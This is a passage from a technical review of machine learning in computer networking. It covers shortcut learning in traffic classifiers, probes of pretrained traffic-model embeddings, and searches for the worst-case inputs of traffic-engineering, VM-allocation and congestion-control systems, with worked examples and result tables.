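Even the fall to 0.398 should be interpreted with care, because unfamiliar input can lower a score by itself, as Yu and colleagues found with zeroed addresses. In *Beyond Measurement Metrics*, Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026) measured how large this effect can be, using the same VPN collection but a model that had to identify the application.

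| Model and input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neural network, IP addresses hidden | 93.6% |
| The same network, with ports, sequence and acknowledgement numbers also hidden in the test | 50.2% |
| The network retrained with all these fields hidden | 91.1% |
| Boosted trees given only the ports and the sequence number | 93.3% |

The first network clearly used the ports and sequence numbers, and those fields are enough for the task by themselves. About 87 per cent of the combinations of source port, destination port and protocol in the collection occur with only one application. But a network retrained without the ports and sequence numbers does nearly as well. Cherepanov and colleagues conclude that much of the performance comes from shortcuts. That is fair for the first network, but the retrained network's 91.1 per cent could come from real properties of the applications or from other shortcuts.

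Yu and colleagues found a sharper contrast in that collection. Given only the destination port, a simple classifier had a macro-F1 48 points lower when the packets of each flow were kept together than when packets were split at random, so it was mostly using the port to recognise flows. Yet removing the port from the full set of fields and retraining lowered the score by only 0.1 points. A field can look decisive in an explanation even if the model would perform almost as well without it.

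Engineers can also check a dataset for misleading patterns before they train a model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, criticise Trustee because its findings are tied to a particular model and explanation method. Their tool, BiasSeeker, ranks packet fields by how much each one reveals about the label, corrected for chance, and an expert then judges the top-ranked fields. They applied it to 19 public datasets. This approach can catch a coincidental pattern that one model ignores but a later one might use. But BiasSeeker scores each field separately, so it can miss patterns that depend on a combination of fields, and it doesn't show whether a given model uses a field.

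Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that not every suspicious field should be deleted. On the six datasets they used to test removal, setting addresses and ports to zero always lowered accuracy. The effect varied for other fields. For example, zeroing the sequence and acknowledgement numbers cut NetMamba's accuracy from 96.2 to 85.7 per cent on one VPN collection, but raised it from 98.0 to 98.6 per cent on a malware collection. They conclude that whether a field is a harmful shortcut depends on the dataset and on where the model will run.

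### Nine models, none judged credible

In January 2025, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues declared a "credibility crisis" in networking research in their editorial *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* They examined eight papers from 2017 to 2023 whose results they could reproduce. The papers describe nine models with F1 scores close to 1, for tasks ranging from intrusion detection to choosing video quality, and the most cited paper had more than 4,200 citations. The editorial calls a model credible if it also performs well in new settings and people understand how it decides well enough to predict when it will fail. None of the nine models met this standard, and the editorial traces every failure to how people had collected, generated, represented or used the training data.

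This is weaker evidence about the field than it sounds. Willinger and colleagues describe their survey as informal and ad hoc, and they looked for papers with high scores. A near-perfect score is a sign of a shortcut, so this choice probably raised the failure rate. Seven of the nine models are the ones in the original Trustee study, and Trustee's six developers are among the editorial's seven authors. Some verdicts are also firmer than they were in 2022, when Jacobs and colleagues listed only "potential" out-of-distribution problems for the video-quality model and for one that identifies operating systems, and "likely" shortcut learning for one that identifies household devices.

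Independent tests by Zhao and colleagues and by Wickramasinghe and colleagues support the verdict on the other two models, ET-BERT and YaTC. The tests found that both models depend heavily on identifiers. The case studies are strong evidence that highly cited models can be badly flawed, but they cannot show how common such flaws are.

Willinger and colleagues want reviewers to reject papers that report only a good test score, and to require authors to rule out underspecification as the main reason for the score. Nobody can literally meet the second demand, because proving that an arbitrary model is free of underspecification is an unsolved problem, according to Jacobs and colleagues. Authors can still report which shortcuts they looked for, how they looked, and how the model performed on data collected elsewhere.

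### Collecting new data to remove a shortcut

Deleting a bad feature often fails because a related one takes its place. The alternative is to change the data so that the feature no longer coincides with the label. In *In Search of netUnicorn*, Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues (2023) do this in a loop: train a model, extract a tree with Trustee, find the cause of any shortcut, collect new data without that cause and train again. Their platform, netUnicorn, makes the repeated collection practical. A researcher describes what traffic to generate and where, and the software runs it on campus machines or rented cloud servers. Each new round took 10 to 20 extra lines of code.

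They tested the loop on a detector for brute-force attacks, in which a program tries one password after another on a website. They trained four kinds of model on traffic from the UCSB campus and tested them on traffic between commercial clouds.

| Round | F1 on campus data | F1 on cloud data | First question in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.56–0.66 | TTL |
| 2 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.61–0.78 | TCP window in the server's first packet |
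| 3 | 0.88–0.97 | 0.92–0.95 | Average size of the client's data segments |

In the first round, almost all the machines producing normal traffic had the same TTL because the campus network has a flat structure. The models treated traffic with other values as attacks and raised false alarms in the clouds. For the second round, Beltiukov and colleagues used a wider mix of machines. The TTL disappeared from the top of the tree, but the TCP window, the amount of data a receiver will accept, replaced it as a shortcut. The window can reflect a server under load but should be only weakly related to password guessing. For the third round, they added more varied normal traffic and made the attack program open a new connection for every guess, which slowed the program down. The campus score fell for all four models and the cloud score rose sharply.

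Other repairs to the second-round problem did less well. Dropping the window feature gave cloud scores from 0.58 to 0.91, depending on the model. Gathering more data under the original plan gave 0.67 to 0.82, slightly better than the first diagnosed repair. Most of the gain therefore came in the third round, which changed both the attack and the normal traffic. Nobody has tested how much of that gain depended on the diagnosis and how much would have come from more varied traffic alone. The window was called a shortcut partly because of the poor cloud scores, so by the third round the clouds had influenced the training data and were no longer a fully independent test.

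The experiment also shows why a tree with no obvious shortcut does not prove that the model is sound. In the first round, nothing in the tree pointed to the window, because the TTL was enough to separate the classes. After the third round, Beltiukov and colleagues saw no obvious shortcut but said they could not guarantee that none remained. When they switched to a different password-guessing program, the average F1 fell to about 0.84. Adding that program's traffic to the training data raised it to 0.93, but this gives little indication of how the model would perform on another program.

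### Looking inside pretrained models and controllers

Pretrained traffic models such as ET-BERT, also called network foundation models, turn each flow into a list of numbers called an embedding. A smaller classifier then uses the embedding for a particular task. *Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (Beltiukov, Guthula and colleagues, 2025) examined the embeddings of four such models directly, without relying on task scores.

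The embeddings of different flows were surprisingly similar, averaging 0.86 on a scale where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. For NetMamba, the average ranged from 0.92 to 0.99. Applying a mathematical transformation to spread out NetMamba's embeddings, then retraining a simple classifier on them, raised F1 by 0.35 on a collection of mobile apps. NetMamba itself did not change, so its embeddings already contained the useful information, but in a form the simple classifier could not use. The gain was only 0.03 on a second dataset. On CIC-IDS2017 it was 0.11, but the spread between runs was 0.27, so that gain is not reliable.

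They also replaced parts of the traffic to see how the embeddings changed. When they replaced the payload, which is the packets' content, the new embedding's similarity to the original was just 0.18 for YaTC, 0.48 for ET-BERT and 0.62 for NetMamba. This is worrying because the content is usually encrypted or missing in practice. The paper's conclusion is that all four models are sensitive to payload, but netFound's similarity stayed at 0.99. The comparison is also uneven, since the payload made up 75 to 100 per cent of the input for the other three models and 33 per cent for netFound.

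In a third test, Beltiukov and colleagues checked whether the embeddings capture network conditions. They generated sets of about 100 flows in an emulator called NetReplica and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart. Depending on the model, the classifier's F1 score was 0.29 to 0.60 when the sets differed only in the congestion controller, and 0.51 to 0.93 when they differed in how routers managed their queues. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a model can be good at labelling traffic yet hold little readily usable information about the network conditions that shaped it.

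Learned controllers pose a further difficulty because their actions affect their later inputs. If a decision tree requests a lower video quality than the model it copies, the buffer fills faster and the next decision starts from a different state. A tree that matches 99 per cent of recorded decisions could therefore behave differently from the model over a whole film.

Recent tools are designed to make explanations easier to use. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents DeRAN, which rewrites learned controllers for mobile networks in readable form. It expresses continuous settings, such as transmission power, as formulas, and discrete choices, such as when to hand a phone over to another cell, as if–then rules with conditions like "channel quality below 5". In *Agua*, Patel, Han and colleagues object that most existing methods only list influential inputs, such as the buffer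 level one step earlier, and leave operators to interpret them. Agua instead explains decisions through higher-level concepts, which for a video player might include a worsening connection. Operators can check such explanations by changing the input or condition named and seeing whether the controller's action changes as predicted, which is the test that the VPN tree failed.

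## Searching for the inputs on which a learned system does worst

An explanation helps with the decisions someone thinks to check. An operator who is about to let a model route traffic also needs to know how bad its decisions can get, even if nobody is attacking the network. A program can search for bad decisions without anyone understanding the model. It feeds the model inputs, compares each result with what was achievable, and moves towards inputs where the difference is larger.

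Most of this work concerns traffic engineering, because a solver can calculate the best possible answer there for any input. The same idea applies to congestion controllers, where the input is a link whose conditions change over time.

### Three choices behind a performance gap

Let Q_target(I) be the score of the tested system on an input I, and Q_ref(I) the score of the reference on the same input. The search tries to

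maximise Q_ref(I) − Q_target(I) over all I in X,

where X is the set of admissible inputs. In traffic engineering, I is a traffic matrix and Q is usually the total traffic delivered. Subtracting the target's score from the reference's keeps out trivial failures. A search for the lowest Q_target alone would return an empty matrix, since no router can deliver traffic that nobody sends.

The tester chooses the reference, the admissible set and the score, and a bad choice of any of them yields failures that mean nothing.

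The strictest reference is the optimum, which a solver computes with full knowledge of the input. This can be unfair to a system that must act before the demand arrives, such as the router in *DOTE* (Perry, Frujeri and colleagues), which is trained to work from past demands alone. In a small example from *LMTE*, two sites each split their traffic to a third site between a direct link and a detour, and the two detours share a link. Every link has capacity 1. In each interval, one site, chosen at random, sends 5/3 and the other sends 5/6. The best fixed split puts 60 per cent of each site's traffic on its direct link, which fills the busiest link. A router given the demands in advance could keep every link at 83 per cent or below. The best fixed split therefore has a gap relative to the optimum, but no algorithm without foresight could close it.

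The reference can also be another algorithm, which suits an operator choosing between two products. Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization*, compared two hand-written packet schedulers, AIFO and SP-PIFO, by searching for the input on which each did worst relative to the other. They counted how often an urgent packet ended up behind a less urgent one. On the worst input for AIFO, AIFO made 37 such errors and SP-PIFO made 6. On the worst input for SP-PIFO, AIFO made 11 and SP-PIFO made 24, so either search alone would have made one scheduler look clearly inferior.

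If the set of allowed inputs is too wide, the search may return a traffic matrix in which one site sends more than its own connection can carry. Namyar and colleagues capped each demand at half the average link capacity, so that no demand could create a bottleneck by itself. If the set is too narrow, the search misses the rare days the operator worries about.

The score has to measure what the operator cares about. LMTE is designed to minimise the maximum link utilisation, which is the load on the busiest link divided by its capacity. Suppose the traffic that has to cross one link is three times what the link can carry. The router could then load ten other links to twice their capacity and the maximum would still be 3, although the routing would do very badly if scored by delivered traffic.

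### Demand pinning, worked by hand

The Microsoft rule mentioned earlier, which could fall 30 per cent short, is called demand pinning. It sends every demand at or below a threshold down its shortest path, then uses a solver to route the larger demands in the remaining capacity. The solver finishes sooner because it has fewer demands to optimise.

Namyar and colleagues show how this goes wrong on a network of five sites. The links 1–2 and 2–3 can each carry 100 units. A detour from 1 to 3 runs through sites 4 and 5, and each of its three links can carry 50. The threshold is 50.

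| Demand | Size | Delivered by demand pinning | Delivered by the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 50 | 50, through site 2 | 50, through sites 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 2 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 to 3 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 250 | 150 | 250 |

The rule puts the small demand on the shortest path and leaves the detour empty. The demand takes 50 units of capacity from each of the two busy links, displacing 100 units of other traffic.

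The gap is 100 units, which is 40 per cent of what the optimum delivers but 29 per cent of the total link capacity of 350, so a percentage can't be interpreted without knowing its denominator. Most of the studies below divide by total link capacity, which makes networks of different sizes easier to compare but gives a smaller percentage.

Varying the size d of the small demand shows why such inputs are hard to find. When d is at most 50, the rule pins the small demand, each of the other two demands loses d units, and the gap is 2d. Above 50, the rule no longer pins it, the solver routes all three demands together, and the gap drops to zero. The worst input, d = 50, is therefore right next to inputs with no gap. A program that starts at d = 70 and tries 69 and 71 gets a gap of zero each time, so the results don't show which way to change d.

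### White-box search: writing the system as equations

Namyar and colleagues' tool, MetaOpt, needs both the rule and the reference to be written as mathematical problems. It chooses the demands in an outer problem and routes them in two inner problems, once by the rule and once optimally.

Standard solvers do not accept nested problems like this. Merging the three problems into one does not work, because a solver maximising the gap would assign the rule worse routes than it would actually produce. MetaOpt replaces the rule's inner problem with conditions that hold only when its routing is the best that the rule allows. The optimal routing problem needs no such conditions, since raising its score also raises the gap.

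For large networks, MetaOpt simplifies the search by limiting each demand to a few preset values. It also divides the network into clusters, searches within each cluster and then fills in the demands between clusters. The table gives the largest gaps MetaOpt found, as shares of total link capacity. POP, the other hand-written method in the table, splits the demands into random groups, gives each group an equal share of every link and routes the groups separately.

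| Network | Sites | Demand pinning | POP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cogentco | 197 | 33.9% | 20.8% |
| Uninett2010 | 74 | 28.4% | 20.2% |
| B4 (Google) | 12 | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| Abilene | 10 | 12.7% | 17.3% |
| SWAN (Microsoft) | 8 | 2.3% | 22.1% |

The matrices on which demand pinning did badly had many demands between distant sites just below the threshold. Namyar and colleagues therefore changed the rule to pin a small demand only if its two ends are close together. With a limit of four hops and a threshold of 1 per cent of average link capacity, the gap became 12.5 times smaller. This kind of repair depends on having a readable rule to edit, which a neural network lacks.

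Running demand pinning and POP side by side and keeping the better answer helped much less. On Cogentco it reduced the gap by only 6 per cent, because MetaOpt found matrices that combined small distant demands, which demand pinning handles badly, with large nearby ones, which POP handles badly. An operator who plans to use a second algorithm as a safeguard should search for inputs on which both do badly.

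MetaOpt was also tested on a problem with a known answer, the worst case of a common rule for packing items into bins. Mathematicians had taken decades to establish the exact worst case and had built an example in which the rule uses eight bins when six would be enough. MetaOpt found the same example.

MetaOpt's main drawback is the expertise it requires. According to the conference slides for *MetaEase* (Karimi, Kakarla and colleagues, 2026), a specialist needs one or two days to put the two lines of demand pinning into the required form. *Towards Safer Heuristics With XPlain* reports the same problem and proposes a simpler language for describing rules, which a compiler translates for MetaOpt. Neither MetaOpt nor this language helps much with a large language model, because nobody can realistically write out its billions of parameters as a problem for a solver.

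### Searching with source code or gradients

*Heuristic Analysis from Source Code via Symbolic-Guided Optimization* (2026), the paper behind those slides, presents MetaEase, which reads the rule's C code and needs equations only for the reference. Engineers who run a rule already have its code. MetaEase first uses KLEE, an existing program-analysis tool, to generate one input for each path through the code. In the example above, this would give one starting point with d at or below 50 and another with d above it. From each starting point, MetaEase then searches for inputs with larger gaps. It estimates the slope of the rule's score by running the code on 100 nearby inputs and fitting a smooth curve. If a step would cross into another code path, as it would by crossing d = 50 in the example, MetaEase picks a nearby input on the same path instead.

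The size of the gap found depends heavily on where the search starts. In an earlier draft of *MetaEase*, the search found gaps of 21.9 per cent for demand pinning on Abilene, 20.5 per cent on B4 and 8.3 per cent on SWAN. When it started from 30 random inputs instead, it found no gap above 0.5 per cent. Starting points suggested by GPT-5, a language model from 2025, did no better. The gaps of 8.3 to 21.9 per cent are larger than MetaOpt's for the same three networks, probably because the MetaEase tests allowed demands four times as large and more routes on small networks.

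Grey-box search suits learned systems better. A neural network's software can compute gradients, which show how the output would change if each input rose slightly. A search can follow these gradients without a mathematical model of every other component. In *End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems*, Namyar, Schapira and colleagues used this approach on a learned traffic-engineering system and found that the system could do six times worse than the optimum, much worse than its designers had found.

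The draft of *MetaEase* compares several kinds of search on DOTE, trained on Abilene to a test accuracy of 99.95 per cent.

| Search | Largest gap found in DOTE, as a share of link capacity |
|---|---|
| MetaEase | 73.1% |
| Grey-box analyser | 71.8% |
| Random inputs | 63.0% |
| Simulated annealing | 61.4% |
| Hill climbing | 58.8% |

Hill climbing tries small changes to the input and keeps the ones that widen the gap. Simulated annealing does the same but sometimes accepts a change that narrows the gap, to escape points where no small change would widen it.

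The third row is the most informative because random matrices alone revealed most of the gap. For demand pinning, MetaEase found gaps up to 7.3 times larger than such simple methods did. The worst inputs for that hand-written rule are few and precisely placed, whereas DOTE seems to do badly over a large part of the range when given demands of up to twice the average link capacity. This is one learned router on one small network, but it suggests that an hour of random testing, with no special tool, is worth doing first.

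| Kind of search | What the tester has to supply | What the result guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| White-box (MetaOpt) | Equations for the system and the reference | The true worst case within the admissible set, if the solver finishes on the exact problem |
| Source code (MetaEase) | C code for the system, equations for the reference | A gap at least this large exists |
| Grey-box | Gradients or other partial access | A gap at least this large exists |
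| Black-box (random search, LENS) | A way to run the system and score its answers | A gap at least this large exists |

### LENS: learning where to look

A company that rents a language model over the internet gets answers but no code, equations or gradients. Alizadeh and colleagues built LENS, which produced the LMTE figures given at the start, for this situation. Random search and hill climbing also work without inside access, but they make little or no use of earlier trials. LENS uses reinforcement learning to make edits that have widened the gap more likely in later trials.

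1. Start from a valid traffic matrix.
2. Let a neural network, the search policy, raise or lower several demands at once.
3. Move the edited matrix to the nearest admissible one. If the operator has limited how far traffic travels, for example, set all demands between more distant sites to zero.
4. Run the tested system and an exact solver on the result. The gap between them is the reward.
5. Store the edit and its reward, and update the search policy from the stored history.
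6. After many rounds, freeze the demands that contribute most to the gap and continue with the others.

Steps 2 to 5 alone tend to find the rough shape of a bad matrix but not its exact values, because one edit changes many demands and can undo earlier progress. Freezing addresses this. For each demand, LENS tries M other admissible values while holding the rest fixed, and calculates

importance = current gap − average gap over the M alternatives.

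In the network of five sites, the current gap is 100. If the demand from 1 to 3 changes from 50 to 10, 30, 70 or 90, the gap becomes 20, 60, 0 and 0 respectively. The average is 20, so the importance is 100 − 20 = 80. If the demand from 1 to 2 changes from 100 to the same four values, the gap becomes 50, 50, 70 and 90. The average is 65, so the importance is 35. LENS would therefore freeze the demand from 1 to 3 first, and that demand does cause the gap.

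With the same search budget, reinforcement learning found gaps 50 to 1,000 per cent larger with freezing than without it. Each trial is slow because it needs a call to the language model and a run of the solver. LENS can save time by measuring the gap only at every fourth edit, which made the search on LMTE 2.8 times faster but reduced the gap it found by 13 per cent.

### What LENS found in three learned systems

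LMTE passes an encoded description of the network and its traffic to an unchanged language model, and small trained layers convert the model's output into split ratios. In Teal, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning proposes the splits, and a separate procedure repairs any that break the capacity limits. The third system, a fine-tuned language model, chooses which jobs to run on a cluster of 200 graphics processors (GPUs), where the goal is to get the most work done.

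| System | On held-out tests | Largest gap, restricted search | Largest gap, unrestricted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMTE | Over 99.5% accuracy | 15.4% of link capacity | 57.5% |
| Teal | Over 99.5% accuracy | 9.4% of link capacity | 64.7% |
| GPU scheduler | Largest gap 4 units | Over 100 units | Not reported |

Every unit of traffic uses capacity on each link it crosses, so even the optimum cannot deliver more than the total link capacity. LMTE's unrestricted gap therefore means that it lost at least 57.5 per cent of the traffic it could have delivered. To deliver as much as it did, the optimum must have sent traffic over fewer than 1.75 links on average, so most of the demand in the matrix was between sites that are neighbours or nearly so. Alizadeh and colleagues had trained LMTE on 20,000 matrices from a gravity model, in which the traffic between two sites is proportional to the product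 of their sizes. That model spreads traffic over all pairs of sites, however far apart, so the unrestricted result shows how LMTE performs on traffic far outside its training data.

The restricted result is harder to dismiss, because each demand and the total stayed within the training data's maxima. The choice of search method mattered much more here than it did for DOTE, since the best of the simpler methods found a gap of only about 5.5 per cent. An engineer who relied on hill climbing or random inputs would have underestimated LMTE's worst-case gap by a factor of nearly three.

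The LMTE paper had reported much milder results, with performance falling by less than 5 per cent under link failures and strongly varying traffic. This does not contradict LENS, because LMTE's tests measured the effect of each disturbance in a chosen set, while LENS looked for the worst matrix it could find. The LMTE paper also proved that some language model can approximate any mapping from a starting state to a good routing as closely as desired, but not that training produces such a model.

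The systems they tested also differed. LMTE's designers used models from the LLaMA family and scored link utilisation. Alizadeh and colleagues retrained LMTE around a Qwen model and scored delivered traffic. They do not say whether the model was given the traffic matrix it had to route or only earlier ones. Its accuracy of over 99.5 per cent suggests that it was given the matrix itself. If so, not knowing the traffic in advance does not explain the gap.

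All the LMTE and Teal results come from one network, B4, with 12 sites. The gaps of the hand-written rules varied widely between networks, from 2 to 34 per cent for demand pinning, and nobody knows whether the learned routers' gaps would too. On B4, the hand-written rules do not look safer than the learned routers. The largest gaps MetaOpt found there were 13.2 per cent for demand pinning and 17.9 per cent for POP, close to LMTE's 15.4 and above Teal's 9.4. The limits on demands differed, so these figures don't support a ranking, but they are a reason not to treat the hand-written rules as a safe default.

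For the GPU scheduler, the rise from 4 units to over 100 is large, but Alizadeh and colleagues do not state how many units the optimum achieved on that input. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the loss was, for example, a tenth of the cluster's work or half of it.

### How likely is the worst input?

The two limits in the restricted search exclude very large demands, but they don't ensure that the pattern of demands is likely. B4 has 132 ordered pairs of sites. A matrix can satisfy both limits when 20 of those pairs have demands as large as any in the training data and the other 112 have none, yet the gravity model would never produce such a matrix. For the GPU scheduler, Alizadeh and colleagues used a better restriction, which kept each input close to some training example. An input close to a training example can still be unlikely, though, and the training examples were themselves random.

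LENS can also limit how many pairs of sites communicate and how far apart they are, to match real traffic, which tends to be sparse and local. The published tests of LMTE and Teal did not use these options, and their effect on the results is hard to predict. For demand pinning on Cogentco, Namyar and colleagues allowed large demands only between sites at most four hops apart. The share of pairs with traffic fell from 54 to 12 per cent, but the gap barely changed, from 33.9 to 33.4 per cent.

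The most careful attempt to define a realistic input comes from cloud computing. *A Performance Analyzer for a Public Cloud's ML-Augmented VM Allocator* (Bostandoost, Namyar and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that places virtual machines, or rented slices of a server, in a large public cloud. One model predicts whether a machine will use much of its processor, another predicts whether it will run for more than two hours, and a hand-written rule uses these predictions to pack the machines onto servers. If the first prediction is too low, a server overloads and the cloud has to move running machines elsewhere, which uses network bandwidth.

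The tool, Sanjesh, searches over the models' predictions and the true outcomes together, and compares the packing rule's performance with that of the same rule given perfect predictions. Three days of production records set limits on the search, including how often each model errs, how often both err on the same machine and which kinds of machine arrive. For example, a model that is right 70 per cent of the time should, with a probability of 99.99 per cent, get between about 644 and 756 of 1,000 predictions right, and the search has to stay within such ranges. A second step looks for machine descriptions that make the real models produce the predictions the search found.

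The operator's usual test was to replay the recorded requests. Bostandoost and colleagues compared the risk of forced moves in this test with the risk in three others.

| Test | Risk compared with replay |
|---|---|
| Worst sequence found by Sanjesh | Up to 4 times |
| The same machines in random order | About 3.5 times |
| Only those machines that occur in the records, topped up with random recorded ones | About 2 times |

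The last row is the strongest evidence, because every machine in that test came from the records and only the combination was new. About 46 per cent of the full sequences had close matches in the records, with arrival times that differed by less than 20 minutes. The rest did not, and the limits on error rates still let the errors fall on exactly the machines where they do the most harm. A factor between two and four is therefore a reasonable warning for this allocator, but not a forecast.

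The study also shows why testing each model separately is not enough. Underestimating processor use and mispredicting lifetime may each be harmless alone, but if both errors affect the same machine, a demanding, long-running job can end up on a server that is already strained.

### Why a failed search proves little

If a search finds an input with a gap of 15.4 per cent, the worst case is at least 15.4 per cent. The search gives no upper bound, because it tries only some of the admissible inputs. Alizadeh and colleagues ran LENS from five random starting conditions and reported the largest gap, but a sixth run might have found a larger one.

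An exact solver can also give an upper bound on the gap. It rules out whole regions of inputs as it runs, and when it finishes, no admissible input can produce a larger gap than the one it found. This works on small networks. On large ones, MetaOpt's shortcuts and time limits remove the guarantee, so its result is only a lower bound, like those of the other methods.

The draft of *MetaEase* tests a simple rule that routes the largest fifth of demands before the rest. On Abilene, MetaOpt had four times as long as MetaEase and found a gap of 0.02 per cent, while MetaEase found one of 30 per cent. On Uninett2010 and Cogentco, MetaOpt found no gap, while MetaEase found gaps of 12.9 and 4.4 per cent. On all three networks, it would have been wrong to conclude from MetaOpt's results that the rule had no serious weakness.

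The tools' rankings also change with how long they run. For demand pinning on Cogentco, the draft reports that MetaEase reached 91 per cent of MetaOpt's gap when MetaOpt ran for eight hours longer. In the later slides by Karimi and colleagues, where both ran for a similar time, MetaEase's gap was 4.5 times as large as MetaOpt's. Alizadeh and colleagues then found that LENS beat MetaEase by a factor of 3.75 on B4, where Karimi and colleagues had put MetaEase at 91 per cent of MetaOpt. Each group's tool does well in that group's tests, and the limits on demands also differed.

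If engineers compare a neural network with the rule it would replace by testing the rule with an exact solver and the network with a black-box search, they will come close to the rule's true worst case but underestimate the network's. The network can then look safer just because its worst inputs are harder to find. A fairer comparison runs the same black-box search on both, with the same admissible inputs, scoring and time limit, and reports the exact solver's result for the rule separately.

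More searching cannot guarantee that losses will never exceed some limit. *Minding the gap between fast heuristics and their optimal counterparts* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes verification tools, which generally check a fixed statement about safety or correctness, from a gap search, which looks for the largest difference between two algorithms. For some learned controllers, engineers can state the limit precisely enough to try to prove that it holds for every admissible input.

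## Stress-testing congestion control and video streaming

Each decision a congestion controller makes changes what it measures next, whereas a traffic matrix stays the same whatever the router does with it. Suppose a link carries 50 megabits per second (Mbps) and a controller sends at 60. The excess waits in a queue at the link. After half a second, 5 megabits are waiting and each new packet arrives 100 milliseconds late. The controller measures the longer delay and slows down. A more cautious controller on the same link would have measured a shorter delay.

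The search program has to control the link rather than feed the controller made-up measurements, because many sequences of made-up measurements could never occur on a real link. It sets the bandwidth, and sometimes the delay or packet loss rate, for each moment of the test, and the controller reacts. Engineers call this sequence of conditions a trace. In video streaming, the feedback loop includes the player's buffer.

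The program can write a whole trace, look at the result and revise the trace, or it can choose each new condition while the controller is running. Choosing during the run lets it exploit a mistake as it happens, but makes a fair comparison harder because two controllers running side by side get out of sync. *AdvNet* avoids this method for that reason.

As in traffic engineering, a stress test should count only the harm that a better system could have avoided. But when a system's actions affect its later inputs, the best possible performance is usually too hard to compute, so much of the work below involves finding something else to compare the system against.

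*Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples* (Gilad, Jay and colleagues, 2019) introduced an approach that later work followed. It used reinforcement learning to train a program that generates conditions in which a protocol performs badly even though good performance is possible. Gilad and colleagues applied the program to video streaming and congestion control, and used the generated conditions to make learned protocols more robust. According to *GENET* (Xia, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), the video version searched for bandwidth traces that widened the gap between the player's performance and the best possible, with a penalty for jagged traces. Xia and colleagues rebuilt it and confirmed that training on its traces gave improvements similar to those originally reported.

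### An adversary that cannot cheat

CCLab, the testing program by Chen and colleagues, applies the same search to learned and hand-written controllers. The learned ones are Orca, in which a neural network periodically adjusts the window of an ordinary TCP algorithm, and Canopy, which builds on Orca and adds formal checks during training. The main measures are utilisation (the share of the available bandwidth that the controller uses) and queueing delay (the time packets spend waiting at the link).

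Chen and colleagues first gave the adversary the negative of the reward that Orca and Canopy learn from, which rises with throughput and falls with packet loss and long delays. The results didn't show which controllers had suffered more, because utilisation and delay trade off against each other. If an adversary pushes a controller from 90 per cent utilisation and 15 milliseconds of queuing delay to 75 per cent and 5 milliseconds, a file download suffers but a video call benefits. The adversary had a similar effect on two hand-written controllers, BBR and Vegas, reducing both utilisation and delay, whereas with Orca and Canopy it mainly lengthened the queues.

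The corrected reward targets utilisation and treats delay as a constraint:

reward = −utilisation − penalty

The penalty is a fixed amount that applies only when the latest queueing delay and the average over the last few steps are both below the controller's usual level. This prevents an adversary from scoring well by pushing a controller towards short queues and low throughput.

A second problem was the traces themselves. An adversary free to choose any bandwidth between 1 and 96 Mbps learned to jump from one extreme to the other and back, which hurts any controller. Chen and colleagues therefore limited the average change between neighbouring steps over a sliding window:

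(1/k) × (|b₁ − b₀| + |b₂ − b₁| + … + |bₖ − bₖ₋₁|) ≤ δ

Here b is the bandwidth at each step, k is the number of steps in the window and δ is the limit. In the main experiment, δ was 48 Mbps, half the range. A link that alternates between 40 and 88 Mbps at every step would still satisfy the limit. The limit rules out the most absurd traces, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily realistic.

### Who lost more under changing bandwidth

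Chen and colleagues trained a separate adversary against each of six controllers, kept the most damaging trace from each and replayed it on the other five. For comparison, they ran every controller on ten random traces within the same limits. Vegas slows down when delays grow, Illinois reacts to both delay and loss, and LP is a low-priority design meant to give way to other traffic.

| Controller | Utilisation, random traces | On the trace built for it | On the worst of the six traces |
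|---|---|---|---|
| Orca (learned) | 95.6% | 85.5% (−10.1) | 83.5% (−12.1) |
| Canopy (learned) | 89.7% | 82.7% (−7.0) | 82.7% (−7.0) |
| Cubic | 94.5% | 86.8% (−7.7) | 75.7% (−18.8) |
| Vegas | 65.2% | 48.4% (−16.7) | 48.4% (−16.7) |
| Illinois | 98.7% | 83.6% (−15.1) | 80.3% (−18.4) |
| LP | 85.6% | 75.4% (−10.2) | 56.0% (−29.6) |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the last column that learned controllers are generally more robust. But Cubic lost less than Orca on the traces built for each controller, and LP lost about the same.

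There is a good argument for using the last column, because all six controllers faced the same six traces and the worst result is the closest available estimate of the true worst case. But four controllers did worse on a trace built for another controller than on their own. Cubic lost 7.7 points on the trace built for it and 18.8 on the trace built for Vegas. The search against Cubic was therefore weak, finding less than half of the known loss, and the searches against Orca and Canopy may have missed just as much.

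On random traces, packets queued for about 12 to 13 milliseconds with both Orca and Cubic. On the trace built for Orca, they queued for 62 milliseconds with Orca and 51 with Cubic, and Cubic also used 95 per cent of the link against Orca's 85. On the trace built for Cubic, the two used nearly the same share of the link, but packets queued for 72 milliseconds with Orca and 44 with Cubic. Cubic was therefore better on both measures on two of the six traces. On the other four, Orca used between 2 and 15 percentage points more of the link, but its packets queued for about 3 milliseconds longer. The higher utilisation is a real advantage for Orca, but a headline figure based on utilisation alone hides the two traces where Orca did worse on both measures.

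The results also depend on which controllers were tested. Canopy is derived from Orca, so the test covers only one family of learned designs. It omits BBR, which the corrupted-readings test below includes. LP, which suffered most, is designed to back off early. Every test used the same base delay (10 milliseconds) and the same rule for setting the queue size.

On the trace built for Canopy, the congestion windows of Orca and Canopy varied about seven times as much as that of the most variable hand-written controller. This contradicted Chen and colleagues' first guess at the reason for the learned controllers' results, which was that a neural network adjusts the window more smoothly than a set of rules does. Plots of Orca and Cubic suggest that the reason may instead be how closely the window tracks bandwidth. Orca's window rose and fell in time with the bandwidth, while Cubic's followed only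 loosely.

LP's rule for adjusting its window lagged behind changes in bandwidth on the trace built for it, in which the bandwidth repeatedly climbed to a peak and then declined. LP did not slow down enough during each decline, so each cycle left a few more packets in the queue. After several cycles, its smoothed delay measurement crossed a threshold, and LP cut its window sharply. It then grew the window back slowly, and delay built up again before LP had caught up with the available bandwidth. Orca used 93 per cent of the link on the same trace.

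### Corrupted delay readings

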